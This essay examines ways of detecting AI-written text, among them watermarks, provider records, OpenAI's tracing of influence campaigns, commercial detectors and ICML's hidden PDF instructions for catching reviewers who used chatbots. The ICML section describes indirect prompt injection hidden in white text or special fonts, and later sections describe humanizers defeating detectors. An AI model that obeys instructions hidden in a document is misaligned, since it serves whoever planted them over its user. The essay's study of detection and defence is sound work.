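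The method works poorly on very short texts. It detected under a quarter of paraphrases cut to 20 words, and its accuracy leveled off at around 50 words. Repeated paraphrasing also weakens it. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites a finding that five rounds can reduce its accuracy by 75%, but cautions that the texts may have lost their original meaning by then. Lost meaning probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since human raters in Sadasivan and colleagues' study thought most of the texts still preserved the content well after five rounds.

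A match also doesn't prove that the model composed the text. Language models sometimes reproduce famous texts from their training data, so the search could flag the Gettysburg Address. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching the training data as well to catch such cases. A harder case arises when a student writes an essay and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar. The corrected essay goes into the database as an output, so a later search will find it even though the student wrote nearly all of it.

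Privacy is another drawback. The stored outputs may contain personal details from users' prompts, and someone could submit guesses to learn what others had asked about. Krishna and colleagues recommend answering only yes or no, limiting the number of queries and restricting the service to trusted users such as teachers. Those limits would also hinder an attacker who keeps rewording a text until it passes. An attacker can run OpenAI's 2019 detector privately, but would have to query this service because only the provider has the database. However, the restrictions would shut out many people with a legitimate reason to check a text. The provider would also have to store outputs for long enough, since a teacher may need to check an essay months after a student generated it. In 2023 OpenAI stored conversations for at least 30 days, even when users had opted out of having their data used.

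The method's largest gap is coverage, because a search of OpenAI's records can't find text from Google's models, and nobody has a central record of what people generate with open-weight models on their own computers. For text that is in the database, the method works on each new model without retraining. Early access to a model wouldn't help outside researchers use this method, because they would still lack the records.

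### Account records and two influence campaigns

In 2019 OpenAI hoped that metadata about accounts and timing would make up for the weakness of detectors. Social networks and email services held most of the useful metadata then. People downloaded GPT-2 and ran it themselves, so OpenAI could not see their prompts. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so the company has the prompts, the outputs and information about where users connect from.

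OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes two campaigns the company traced in this way. A group in Russia ran a supposed research platform in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. A group in Iran sent editors articles about the US-Iran conflict under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI banned both groups' accounts.

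News coverage of the report doesn't explain how OpenAI first noticed the accounts, but it does describe the evidence connecting them to the campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators wrote their prompts mostly in Russian and Persian and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. Many ordinary people also use VPNs, so VPN use alone is weak evidence.

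OpenAI learned more from the content of the prompts. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) notes that these reports discussed wages, hiring and firing at the center. OpenAI inferred that the operators controlled the center and weren't just employees or observers. The operators also asked about Politology, a successor to the influence network of the late Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, far more often than about any other Russian organization, but OpenAI could not establish that Politology was behind the campaign.

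Even a text detector that classified every article correctly would have missed most of this. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the Russian operators using its models to create campaign content. The center published more than 60 articles, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026). Many contained original research, much of it done by local employees who apparently did not know they worked for Russians. The detector would have flagged little, which would have made the center look more legitimate.

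OpenAI rates a campaign's reach on a scale from 1 to 6, and few of the campaigns it tracks score above 2. It rated the Russian campaign 5, its first at that level, and the Iranian articles 4. In Peru, the Russian operators claimed to have posed as education officials and told schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. During protests in Bolivia, the Russian operators released a fake recording about a plan to cut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny.

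These ratings don't measure how persuasive ChatGPT's writing was. The Russian campaign relied on paid staff, false identities, and forged documents and audio, though it used ChatGPT to help with some of the documents and with scripts for the recordings. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI did not assume their reports of success were true.

The Iranian campaign is better evidence about machine-assisted text, because its operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles themselves. About a dozen small and medium outlets published or republished almost 100 of them, and one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. But the operators' batches of social media comments drew few likes or replies, and OpenAI rated that part of the campaign 2. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, an analysis of similar campaigns, also found that AI-made content had reached few real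 users. Reach seems to have depended more on getting past an editor than on producing a lot of text.

Account monitoring did not stop these articles before they were published. The first one that OpenAI identified appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026, the month of the announcement. Banning the accounts takes ChatGPT away from the operators, but they can still write, hire people and email editors.

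OpenAI did explain how it found an earlier campaign. Its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, describes accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to the institute's website. OpenAI's models had not written the website's content, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. Some of it was old articles, some under the wrong author's name. AI-generated text was therefore a useful first clue, much as OpenAI had expected in 2019.

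A case involving China showed the same kind of mismatch between an account and its public identity. CyberScoop reports that the operators posed as Americans on X and YouTube but wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese. Those platforms would see only the English posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the company's approach as looking for patterns of behavior instead of judging single exchanges with a model.

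Operators can avoid showing the whole pattern to any one company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) warns that they may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Lautman cites a July 2026 investigation that found invoices for both ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions at Politology. OpenAI would see only the ChatGPT prompts and Anthropic only the Claude prompts, unless the companies shared information.

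If the operators ran an open-weight model on their own computers, neither company would see their prompts, including the internal reports about wages and hiring, or have an account to ban. Social networks could still notice accounts that post together, and journalists could check whether a supposed author exists. OpenAI had these defenses in mind in 2019, and they work regardless of how the operators produced the text.

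OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, but we can't tell from that number how many operators use open models, because OpenAI's account records would not include them. OpenAI has these records because it now keeps its main models on its own servers, and a longer head start for outside researchers would not have produced them. A provider that publishes a model's weights has no such records for anyone who runs the model elsewhere.

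### Hidden instructions in ICML's submissions

Someone who can't see a chatbot's records may still control the document that a user gives it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used such control in 2026 to enforce its rules on peer review. Reviewers worked under one of two policies. Policy A banned language models, and Policy B allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either would be fine.

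Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain on behalf of the conference how they caught people who broke the ban. They made a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, that told language models to include both phrases in any review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form, the review would usually contain both phrases.

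The idea came from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Nihar Shah, who was also ICML's scientific integrity chair. In one version, the hidden instruction was to begin the review by citing a made-up source with a random surname and year. The citation appeared in 98.6% of the generated reviews on average. The simplest way to hide an instruction was to use white text on a white page. Another way was to use a special font that shows people a harmless sentence while the file contains different words for a program to read.

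Over 94% of the marked reviews kept their mark after another language model reworded them. Paraphrasing weakens statistical watermarks because they depend on word choice, but a citation is part of the content, so a good paraphrase keeps it.

### False alarms and the human check

ICML flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of those it received, so the total was roughly 80,000. If people had written every review, an ordinary detector with a 1% false positive rate would still have flagged about 800. ICML did not use an ordinary detector, although NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, has.

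The planted phrases allow a much lower error rate because ICML chose each paper's phrases at random. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging at least one review under Policy A at 0.0001. They don't show the calculation, but a rough version gives a similar answer. The dictionary of 170,000 phrases has 170,000 × 169,999 / 2 possible pairs, or about 14.4 billion. If an honest review happens to contain six of those phrases, it contains 15 pairs, and the probability that ICML drew one of them for that paper is 15 in 14.4 billion, or about one in a billion. For 80,000 such reviews, the probability of at least one false alarm is at most about 0.00008.

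This calculation needs no sample of human writing. Rao and colleagues point out that a detector based on style may repeatedly and wrongly flag someone who naturally writes like a chatbot. Neither a person's style nor gradual changes in how people write affects which phrases are drawn, so a reviewer with a chatbot's vocabulary is no more likely than anyone else to use the pair that ICML chose for a paper.

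Using two phrases also solved a problem with the single citation, which could match by chance too often to flag any review under the usual correction for multiple tests. To keep the probability of any false alarm below 1% across 10,000 reviews, that correction allows each review a false alarm rate of only one in a million. Rao and colleagues could choose from 109,989 citations, so an honest review that contained one of them would match by chance about nine times in a million. They developed a less conservative statistical test, which produced no false alarms on more than 10,000 reviews. ICML instead used pairs of phrases, which made accidental matches far rarer.

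The formula covers accidental matches, but a reviewer who found the hidden text might also quote both phrases to warn the organizers. A person therefore checked that each flagged review was not simply mentioning the watermark.

The penalty made such care necessary. ICML requires some submissions to have a reciprocal reviewer, a person who reviews other papers in connection with their own submission. It rejected 497 papers, about 2% of the total, because their reciprocal reviewers broke Policy A. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers, each of whom had more than half of their reviews flagged, along with all their reviews.

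Different counts of the reviewers have circulated because ICML corrected its announcement. Agarwal and colleagues originally linked the 497 rejected papers to 506 reciprocal reviewers. According to the March 26 correction, 506 is the number of all flagged reviewers. Of these, 398 were the reciprocal reviewers for the 497 papers, and the other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

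### Why planted instructions catch only careless use

Reviewers could defeat the method by deleting the hidden text, removing the odd phrases from the answer or writing the review in their own words after reading a chatbot's summary. The technique was publicly known for almost the entire review period. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless cases, in which someone uploads the PDF and copies the answer directly.

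The 1% is therefore a minimum, and the true rate could be much higher. Rao and colleagues cite an estimate that AI had at least assisted with 15.8% of the 2024 reviews for ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because ICML looked for copied text in reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models, while the ICLR estimate includes reviews that people only polished with AI.

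The method also depends on chatbots following instructions inside a document. Shortly before ICML's submission deadline, most of the leading models did so in over 80% of the organizers' tests. But attackers use the same technique, known as indirect prompt injection, to make AI systems leak data or take harmful actions, so developers have good reason to block it. More secure models would also ignore ICML's instruction, so the method would catch fewer people, though its false alarm rate would stay low.

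Organizers can test whether planted instructions still work before each conference by uploading a few marked papers to the chatbots that reviewers are likely to use. They need only ordinary customer access, and they can change the wording or the hiding place if the old one stops working. The method requires the person checking to supply the document, so conferences and funding agencies can use it on the papers and proposals they send out, but editors can't use it on unsolicited articles.

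## Detectors in use at conferences, publishers and schools

Editors, teachers and conference organizers who receive finished texts usually can't check a chatbot's records or look for a planted phrase, so many use detectors. By 2026 the best detectors were finding a great deal of undisclosed machine writing while flagging almost nothing written before ChatGPT. But a high score can't show whose ideas a text contains, and it may reflect editing that the rules allow. A commercial humanizer could still get most machine text past the same detectors.

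### How base rates affect accusations

The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common machine writing is, as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and someone runs it on 10,000 texts. If 10% of them are machine-written, it flags 900 of the 1,000 machine texts and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so 90 of its 990 flags (9%) are wrong. If only 1% are machine-written, it flags 90 machine texts and 99 human ones, so 99 of its 189 flags (52%) are wrong. In general, if π is the share of texts that are machine-written,

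share of flags that are wrong = FPR(1 − π) / [FPR(1 − π) + TPR·π]

With an FPR of 0.01%, about the rate that Pangram claims, the detector would wrongly flag about one text in either case.

In some places machine writing is now so common that even the weaker detector's flags would be strong evidence. If half of the 10,000 texts were machine-written, only 50 of that detector's 4,550 flags would be wrong. But honest writers still have a 1% chance of a false flag on each text, however many other people cheat, and their chance of getting at least one grows with each assignment.

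### The NeurIPS position paper track

In 2026 NeurIPS required papers in its position paper track, which argue for a point of view, to be substantially human-written. Authors could use AI on the text only for copy-editing or similar minor changes, and had to declare any use. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (2026), by the track's chairs, explains how they enforced these rules.

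They used Pangram 3.3.2, which divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags each window it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI-generated text. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. A flagged window can include human sentences, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that AI wrote every word.

The chairs found this number surprisingly high and ran several checks. They tested Pangram on 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, because these papers resemble position papers and predate ChatGPT. None scored 50% or higher. That result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.9%, or 18 papers in a group of 969, though the rate should be lower at the stricter thresholds the chairs used for most rejections.

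The chairs were also concerned that a little machine text could cause Pangram to flag a long window. When they used windows of about 100 words, the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. But Pangram also missed more machine text. Only seven of ten position papers that the chairs generated with ChatGPT scored at least 90%, whereas all ten had with the longer windows. The chairs still chose the shorter windows to reduce the risk of overstating AI use, but they reported the FAccT results only for the longer ones.

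Finally, they took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 work on it in twelve ways, from proofreading to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses but none of the permissible edits. It never flagged a passage in which GPT-5.5 had written 20% or less of the text.

The chairs then combined the scores with information about the authors:

| Score | Additional grounds | Outcome | Papers |
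|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | none | rejected without appeal | 77 |
| 80% or more | an author had submitted several solo papers, at least one above 80%, or had another paper rejected | rejected without appeal | 79 |
| 50% or more | the authors declared no AI use or made no declaration | rejected without appeal | 22 |
| 80–90% | none | rejected unless the authors supplied evidence by June 15 | 123 |

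In all, they rejected 178 papers (18.4%) outright and asked for evidence on 123 more (12.7%).

### Copy-editing, appeals and ownership of ideas

Other evidence suggests that detectors may flag text after permitted copy-editing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. But after Gemini 3 Flash revised each abstract without seeing the rest of the article, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%.

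The prompts probably explain much of the difference from the chairs' results. Karr and colleagues asked for better, more human-sounding prose and required at least some changes, while the chairs' proofreading prompt allowed only corrections to spelling, punctuation, grammar and citations. Asking a chatbot to "improve" a paper may put an author at risk of being flagged even if asking it to correct punctuation does not. The chairs also tested only ten passages, so their finding of zero flags is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. Requiring a high score protects an author who had a chatbot improve a few paragraphs, but not one who had it improve the whole paper.

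The subject of a paper may matter too. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 24% of those in political science, but only 2% in chemistry. Position papers are closer in style to the first two. However, Pangram flagged none of the older abstracts in those fields, so the difference probably reflects real AI use more than a tendency to flag argumentative prose.

The lack of an appeal is harder to defend, especially for the 79 papers in the second row of the table. Some authors whose papers scored between 80% and 90% could submit evidence, while others with scores in the same range could not, because a coauthor had another paper rejected. The rejection of that other paper is weak evidence about who wrote the paper in question. The chairs answered that they had set conservative thresholds and it would be wrong to burden the research community with making finer distinctions. They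 wanted authors who use AI extensively to keep records. An appeal required a version history showing the paper before and after the main AI edits, and an analysis showing that those edits added no new substance.

Even a perfect detector would not settle which uses of AI to punish. Jessica Hullman's *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026) uses a simple model in which 40% of authors do their own thinking and writing, 40% leave most of both to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but let AI write them up. A detector flags the last two groups alike, so a third of the flagged papers contain the authors' own ideas. If rejecting one of those is twice as bad as accepting a paper with AI's ideas, rejecting every flagged paper does as much harm as good. If the share who use AI only for the writing grows to 25% and the first group shrinks to 35%, a flag alone no longer justifies rejection.

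The NeurIPS rule banned AI-written text regardless of who had the ideas, so the flags on the last group were correct under it. The chairs argued that reviewers can't tell from such text whether its authors supplied the ideas and checked every line, yet have to do the work of finding out. Hullman had some sympathy with this argument. She thought a flood of poor AI-written papers was currently a bigger threat to science than discouraging people from writing with AI.

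### The reviews at ICLR 2026

In November 2025 Pangram ran its detector on the public reviews of papers submitted to the ICLR conference. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that the detector classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half.

As a control, Pangram scanned reviews from 2022. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, its detector classified none of the more than 10,000 reviews as fully AI-generated and 12 as AI-edited. Finding none in 10,000 suggests a false positive rate of at most about 0.03%, or 23 of the 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference. Nearly all of the 15,899 flags should therefore be right, unless human reviewers now write very differently. The control would be weaker if Pangram had trained on some of the 2022 reviews, as it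 had on some of ICLR's older papers.

The fully AI-generated reviews gave papers an average score of 4.4, compared with 4.1 for human reviews. Emi concluded that reviewers were using AI to judge the papers as well as to write the reviews. Another possible explanation is that reviewers who take less care are more lenient. Reviewers had reason to hurry, since each had to review five papers in two weeks.

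ICLR did not punish anyone based on a detector score alone. It allowed reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar, and asked authors who suspected an AI-generated review to look for other evidence, such as false claims. r02b explains in *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* that ICLR used detectors on papers only to choose which ones its area chairs should examine.

### Substack, online forums and publishers

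McPhee (2026), in *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature*, reports that readers of the newsletter platform Substack can run Pangram on any post published since the afternoon of July 21, 2026, and see what percentage of it is AI-written. Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, said that undisclosed AI use undermines trust in authorship. Net Influencer's *Substack Launches AI-Detection Tools With Pangram to Flag AI Generated Content* (2026) adds that the tool needs more than 100 words and that writers can publish a statement about how they work. Writers can also scan their drafts and remove results they consider wrong.

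That last option makes a false flag less harmful, but it also lets someone remove a correct one. 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’* reported that some writers still objected: those who use AI complained of discrimination, and those who don't feared being falsely flagged. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer reported that Pangram classified machine text as human when he placed it within human text, and human text as machine-generated when he placed it within machine text. This probably happens because Pangram scores whole windows of text instead of sentences, and it makes the tool unreliable for judging a single paragraph.

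Asking users to disclose AI use worked poorly for the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Some who had barely used AI wrote unnecessary disclosures, while some who had generated their posts claimed to have edited them substantially (EA Forum, 2026). In July the forum began automatically labeling posts by their Pangram scores, using broad bands such as "Mostly AI-written".

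A book or magazine publisher's choice of detector can decide whether an innocent writer gets into trouble. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, ran five detectors on ten of its own articles from 2020 to 2022. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that Pangram rated every article 0% AI, and Originality.ai and Grammarly gave none more than 9%. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5% to 76%, and Sidekicker's from 71% to 100%. Ten articles are too few to establish that a detector is safe, though they can expose a bad one. The Guild advised publishers never to rely on a score alone, to disclose their methods and to let authors defend themselves.

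### Schools and writers working in a second language

A teacher may also misunderstand the score. As Schnell points out, "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks machine-written. At NeurIPS the score had the last meaning, and a teacher can't work out from that share how likely the verdict is to be wrong.

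The best-known evidence that detectors are unfair is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese forum for students of the TOEFL, an English test, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The average false positive rate was 61% on the TOEFL essays and 5% on the American ones. All but two of the TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one detector.

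Liang and colleagues attributed the higher false positive rate on TOEFL essays to low perplexity, since learners with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose more predictable words. When they had ChatGPT make the vocabulary of those essays sound more native, the rate fell to 12%. The rate on the American essays rose to 57% after ChatGPT simplified them. Most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2. The two groups of essays also differed in topic and in the writers' ages.

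Later studies suggest that the bias depends on the detector and the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) confirmed that the TOEFL essays are more predictable than the American ones. In Czech, however, learners' essays were less predictable than native speakers' essays, apparently because the learners' grammatical errors outweighed the effect of their limited vocabulary. None of the three kinds of detector tested was systematically biased against the learners. Genre could matter much more. The simplest detector wrongly flagged 9% of learners' essays and 6% of native speakers' essays, but 80% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT.

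*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 free detectors on manuscripts written in English by non-native speakers, taken from an editing company's archive of 135,389 documents. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rate was near zero for Binoculars, 25% for Fast-DetectGPT and about 100% for simple likelihood tests. After professional editing by native speakers, Fast-DetectGPT's rate rose to 32%, while the rate for MAGE's detector fell from 17% to 8%. The study included no native writers for comparison, so it does not show whether false positive rates are higher for non-native writers.

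OpenAI's 2019 detector flagged 93% of the unedited manuscripts, and Jabarian and Imas found that it flagged 95% of other human writing. The similar results make it more likely that the detector now fails mainly by flagging human text, unless both teams misread its output in the same way.

The most reassuring result for current commercial detectors comes from a study of 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the five essays in each application. Among applicants from the three years before ChatGPT, it flagged at least one essay from 0.8%. They found no evidence that it flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. There were so few false flags that the study could have missed a small difference between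 groups, but not one as large as that found in 2023.

In the 2025 admissions cycle of a program that banned AI-written essays, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. It flagged 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Even an unbiased detector will lead to more accusations against international applicants if they are more likely to use AI, perhaps for help with their English.

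These studies measure false flags, which don't always lead to false accusations, since a teacher can ignore a flag or ask to see a student's drafts. Schools also can't rely on one favorable test for long, because a detector's effectiveness often changes in much less than a semester as companies update their models, according to guidance from the University of Kentucky (2026).

### Experienced human readers

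The admissions office in that study did not use a detector, but its staff could act on their own suspicions. When five of them judged up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written, their AUROC was 0.70. GPTZero classified as human about a third of the essays they thought were probably AI-written. They gave lower marks to essays they suspected. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a drop of 1.5 percentage points in an applicant's chance of admission, after Isley and colleagues adjusted for about 400 other characteristics. Some applicants who wrote their own essays were probably penalized too.

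Some people who often use language models for writing recognize machine text much better than people who don't. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid readers to distinguish articles by American journalists from machine-written ones on the same topics. Four readers who didn't use language models for writing caught 57% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones. Five who often used them for writing or editing went on to judge 300 articles, including some that a model had paraphrased or humanized, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one.

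| Judge | Machine articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experienced readers | 99.3% | 0% |
| The same readers individually | 59.3–97.3% | 1.3–12% |
| Pangram | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| GPTZero | 85.3% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars, strict threshold | 40.0% | 0% |

The readers noticed overused words such as "crucial" and "vibrant", and also formulaic structure and vague, optimistic endings, which paraphrasing often left in place. Unlike a detector, they could explain their verdicts, so an accused writer could respond to their reasons.

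A single experienced reader is not enough, however. One of the five took informality as a sign of a human author and caught none of the humanized articles from OpenAI's o1-pro. Another wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles in that round. Each reader earned $2 per article, so a panel of five costs $10 per article, which a school could afford for a disputed essay but not for every assignment. The test used polished journalism and models from 2024, so its results may be a poor guide to how well such a panel would judge students' essays today.

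### Ordinary use and deliberate evasion

The scans at NeurIPS, ICLR and the public policy program found so much machine writing because many people had submitted it with little or no disguise, even where the rules prohibited it. Detectors now work well against this kind of use. The scans can't show how many other people disguised their text successfully.

AI-generated text can be easy to disguise. Karr and colleagues also ran their abstracts through Undetectable AI, a commercial humanizer. Pangram's detection rate for abstracts that Gemini had written or revised fell from 81–87% to 1.5–3.4%, and GPTZero's fell from about 60% to 4%. They did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so a cheat might have to repair them by hand. In Jabarian and Imas's 2025 test, Pangram caught nearly all the output of another humanizer, StealthGPT, so evading detection depends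 on the humanizer and perhaps on its version.

A student who has a chatbot polish an essay and sees no reason to hide it may therefore be more likely to get caught than one who generates the whole essay and pays to disguise it. Penalties also give people more reason to disguise their text. A writer on Substack can keep scanning and editing a draft until it passes. A humanizer can't supply the version history that NeurIPS requested, but an author could have a chatbot write a series of fake drafts.

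## How much early access contributed

The head start that researchers got with GPT-2 contributed little to the detectors that conferences, publishers and schools use in 2026. The staged release probably led to good GPT-2 detectors some months earlier, and it left a public collection of samples that researchers used for years. Most later defenses depended on things the delay did not provide, such as downloadable models, paid access to new ones or a provider's cooperation.

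### What each defense needed

If OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 in February 2019, both defenders and attackers could have generated as many samples as they liked from the first day. Therefore, only what defenders got done before attackers could run the full model can be credited to the delay.

| Defense | What its makers needed | Did the 2019 delay provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own GPT-2 detectors | the full model, which OpenAI had | only the time to build them |
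| Outside detectors for the full GPT-2 | samples of its writing | yes, from May |
| GLTR | the smallest GPT-2's weights, and samples | the samples, yes |
| Grover | news articles and computing power | no |
| DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars | downloadable weights | no, it postponed those of the larger GPT-2 models |
| Pangram, GPTZero and similar products | samples from each new model | no |
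| Watermarks, stored outputs, account monitoring | the provider's cooperation | no |
| Planted instructions | a chatbot account and control of the document | no |

The samples from the full model are the clearest benefit because they are well suited to training a detector. Attackers could download them too, but half a million documents on random subjects are not much help to someone who needs propaganda on a particular subject.

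The delay also hurt defenders. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, complained in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that OpenAI had shown journalists its most capable model while at first giving only a weaker one to researchers who wanted to defend against it.

None of the defenses in the table came from partner-only access. Cornell and Middlebury mainly helped OpenAI decide whether to release the next model, and Texas, the partner that worked on detection, eventually published an experiment on a version of GPT-2 that anyone could download. The terms may have discouraged partners from doing more. According to a summary by Solaiman and colleagues, partners could use the model only for purposes listed in their contract, had to report to OpenAI every four weeks, and had to submit any paper for safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block a paper only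 on safety grounds. The contract limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. The Grover team, by comparison, gave its largest model to more than 30 research teams, although Zellers found it time-consuming to check every applicant.

The passage of time may have helped more than the partnerships did. OpenAI based its November detector on RoBERTa, which Facebook published only in July 2019. Nucleus sampling, which gave the best training data for detectors, also dates from the months of the delay. OpenAI could therefore release the full model with a detector that was about 95% accurate, while in February it could have offered nothing nearly as good. But it would have had the same detector in November even if it had released the model at once. The delay spared the public nine months of access to the model without the detector, and the value of that depends on how much harm people would have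 done with GPT-2 in those months.

### Two students and a copy of GPT-2

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen were master's students at Brown University, with no experience in language modeling, when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and published the weights in August 2019. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They rebuilt the training data as OpenAI had, by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and reported perplexities similar to the original model's on most test sets.

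OpenAI had published the full model's samples in May, so defenders had a lead of about three months on a model of this size, instead of the six OpenAI's schedule allowed. The students built their model quickly partly because they could adapt Grover's training code, which the Grover team had published to help defenders. They also used the team's argument, writing that large language models were the best available means of countering machine text and that releasing theirs was a reasonable first step.

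Others could have done the same, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had replicated it, announced that he would publish his version but changed his mind after talking with researchers. His copy may not have been as good as the original. In an *Addendum* he admitted that it was not identical to OpenAI's model and that he had let training and test data mix when he evaluated it.

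Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, predicted in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that someone would put a version online within a few months. He still thought withholding the model was worthwhile, because it gave lawmakers some time to respond and made researchers argue about publication while the stakes were still low. On that view, the replication shortened the delay without defeating its purpose. It did more to undermine the idea that detector builders would have the model to themselves for a long time.

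### Little misuse to defend against

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three tiers: people with few skills, people able to build a product such as a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. OpenAI watched public forums where the first two tiers tend to gather. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, from people who seemed to understand little about machine learning, and this talk had declined by mid-May. OpenAI saw no working tools or campaigns. It knew that several governments had experimented with language models, but admitted that it could not see what such groups were doing.

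Delaying the full model probably doesn't explain why OpenAI had no strong evidence of misuse by November. Anyone could download the 355-million-parameter model from May and the 774-million one from August, and readers in Cornell's study found the August model's stories almost as credible as the full model's. If many people had wanted to flood the internet with GPT-2's writing, some of them would probably have started with those smaller models. OpenAI also noted in November that others had released larger models since August.

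GPT-2 was awkward to use for propaganda. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) recalled in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* that Middlebury had needed a large collection of manifestos and 10 to 12 hours of training to make GPT-2 imitate one ideology. The result always sounded like a manifesto, and a model trained for one ideology could not easily switch to another. GPT-3 needed only a few sample posts in the prompt to imitate an ideology.

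The misuse that occurred was often not what OpenAI had expected. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, and that its first safeguards had focused too much on influence operations. It had not expected so much spam for dubious medical products, or so many users role-playing racist fantasies. It had also limited output length because it feared long fake articles, but the limits had little effect on violations. Jack Clark, a coauthor of the original GPT-2 announcement, later warned about using imagined future risks to justify present policy, in remarks quoted by Willison (2024).

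The generators that brought machine-generated text into everyday use arrived about three years after the release of the full GPT-2. By then, the detectors developed through early access were of little use.

### What defenders got with GPT-3 and ChatGPT

GPT-3 was a better candidate for a defender-first release than GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that people trying to pick out machine-written news articles of about 200 words were right 76% of the time for the smallest version and little better than chance for the largest. OpenAI also kept the weights private, so it could have given detector builders access before everyone else.

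OpenAI restricted access to GPT-3 for about 17 months, from June 2020, when it opened a private beta for approved customers, to November 2021, when it let any developer in a supported country sign up. That was nearly twice as long as GPT-2's staged release, but the people with access were mostly customers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* reports that by March 2021 "tens of thousands" of developers were using GPT-3 to produce 4.5 billion words a day.

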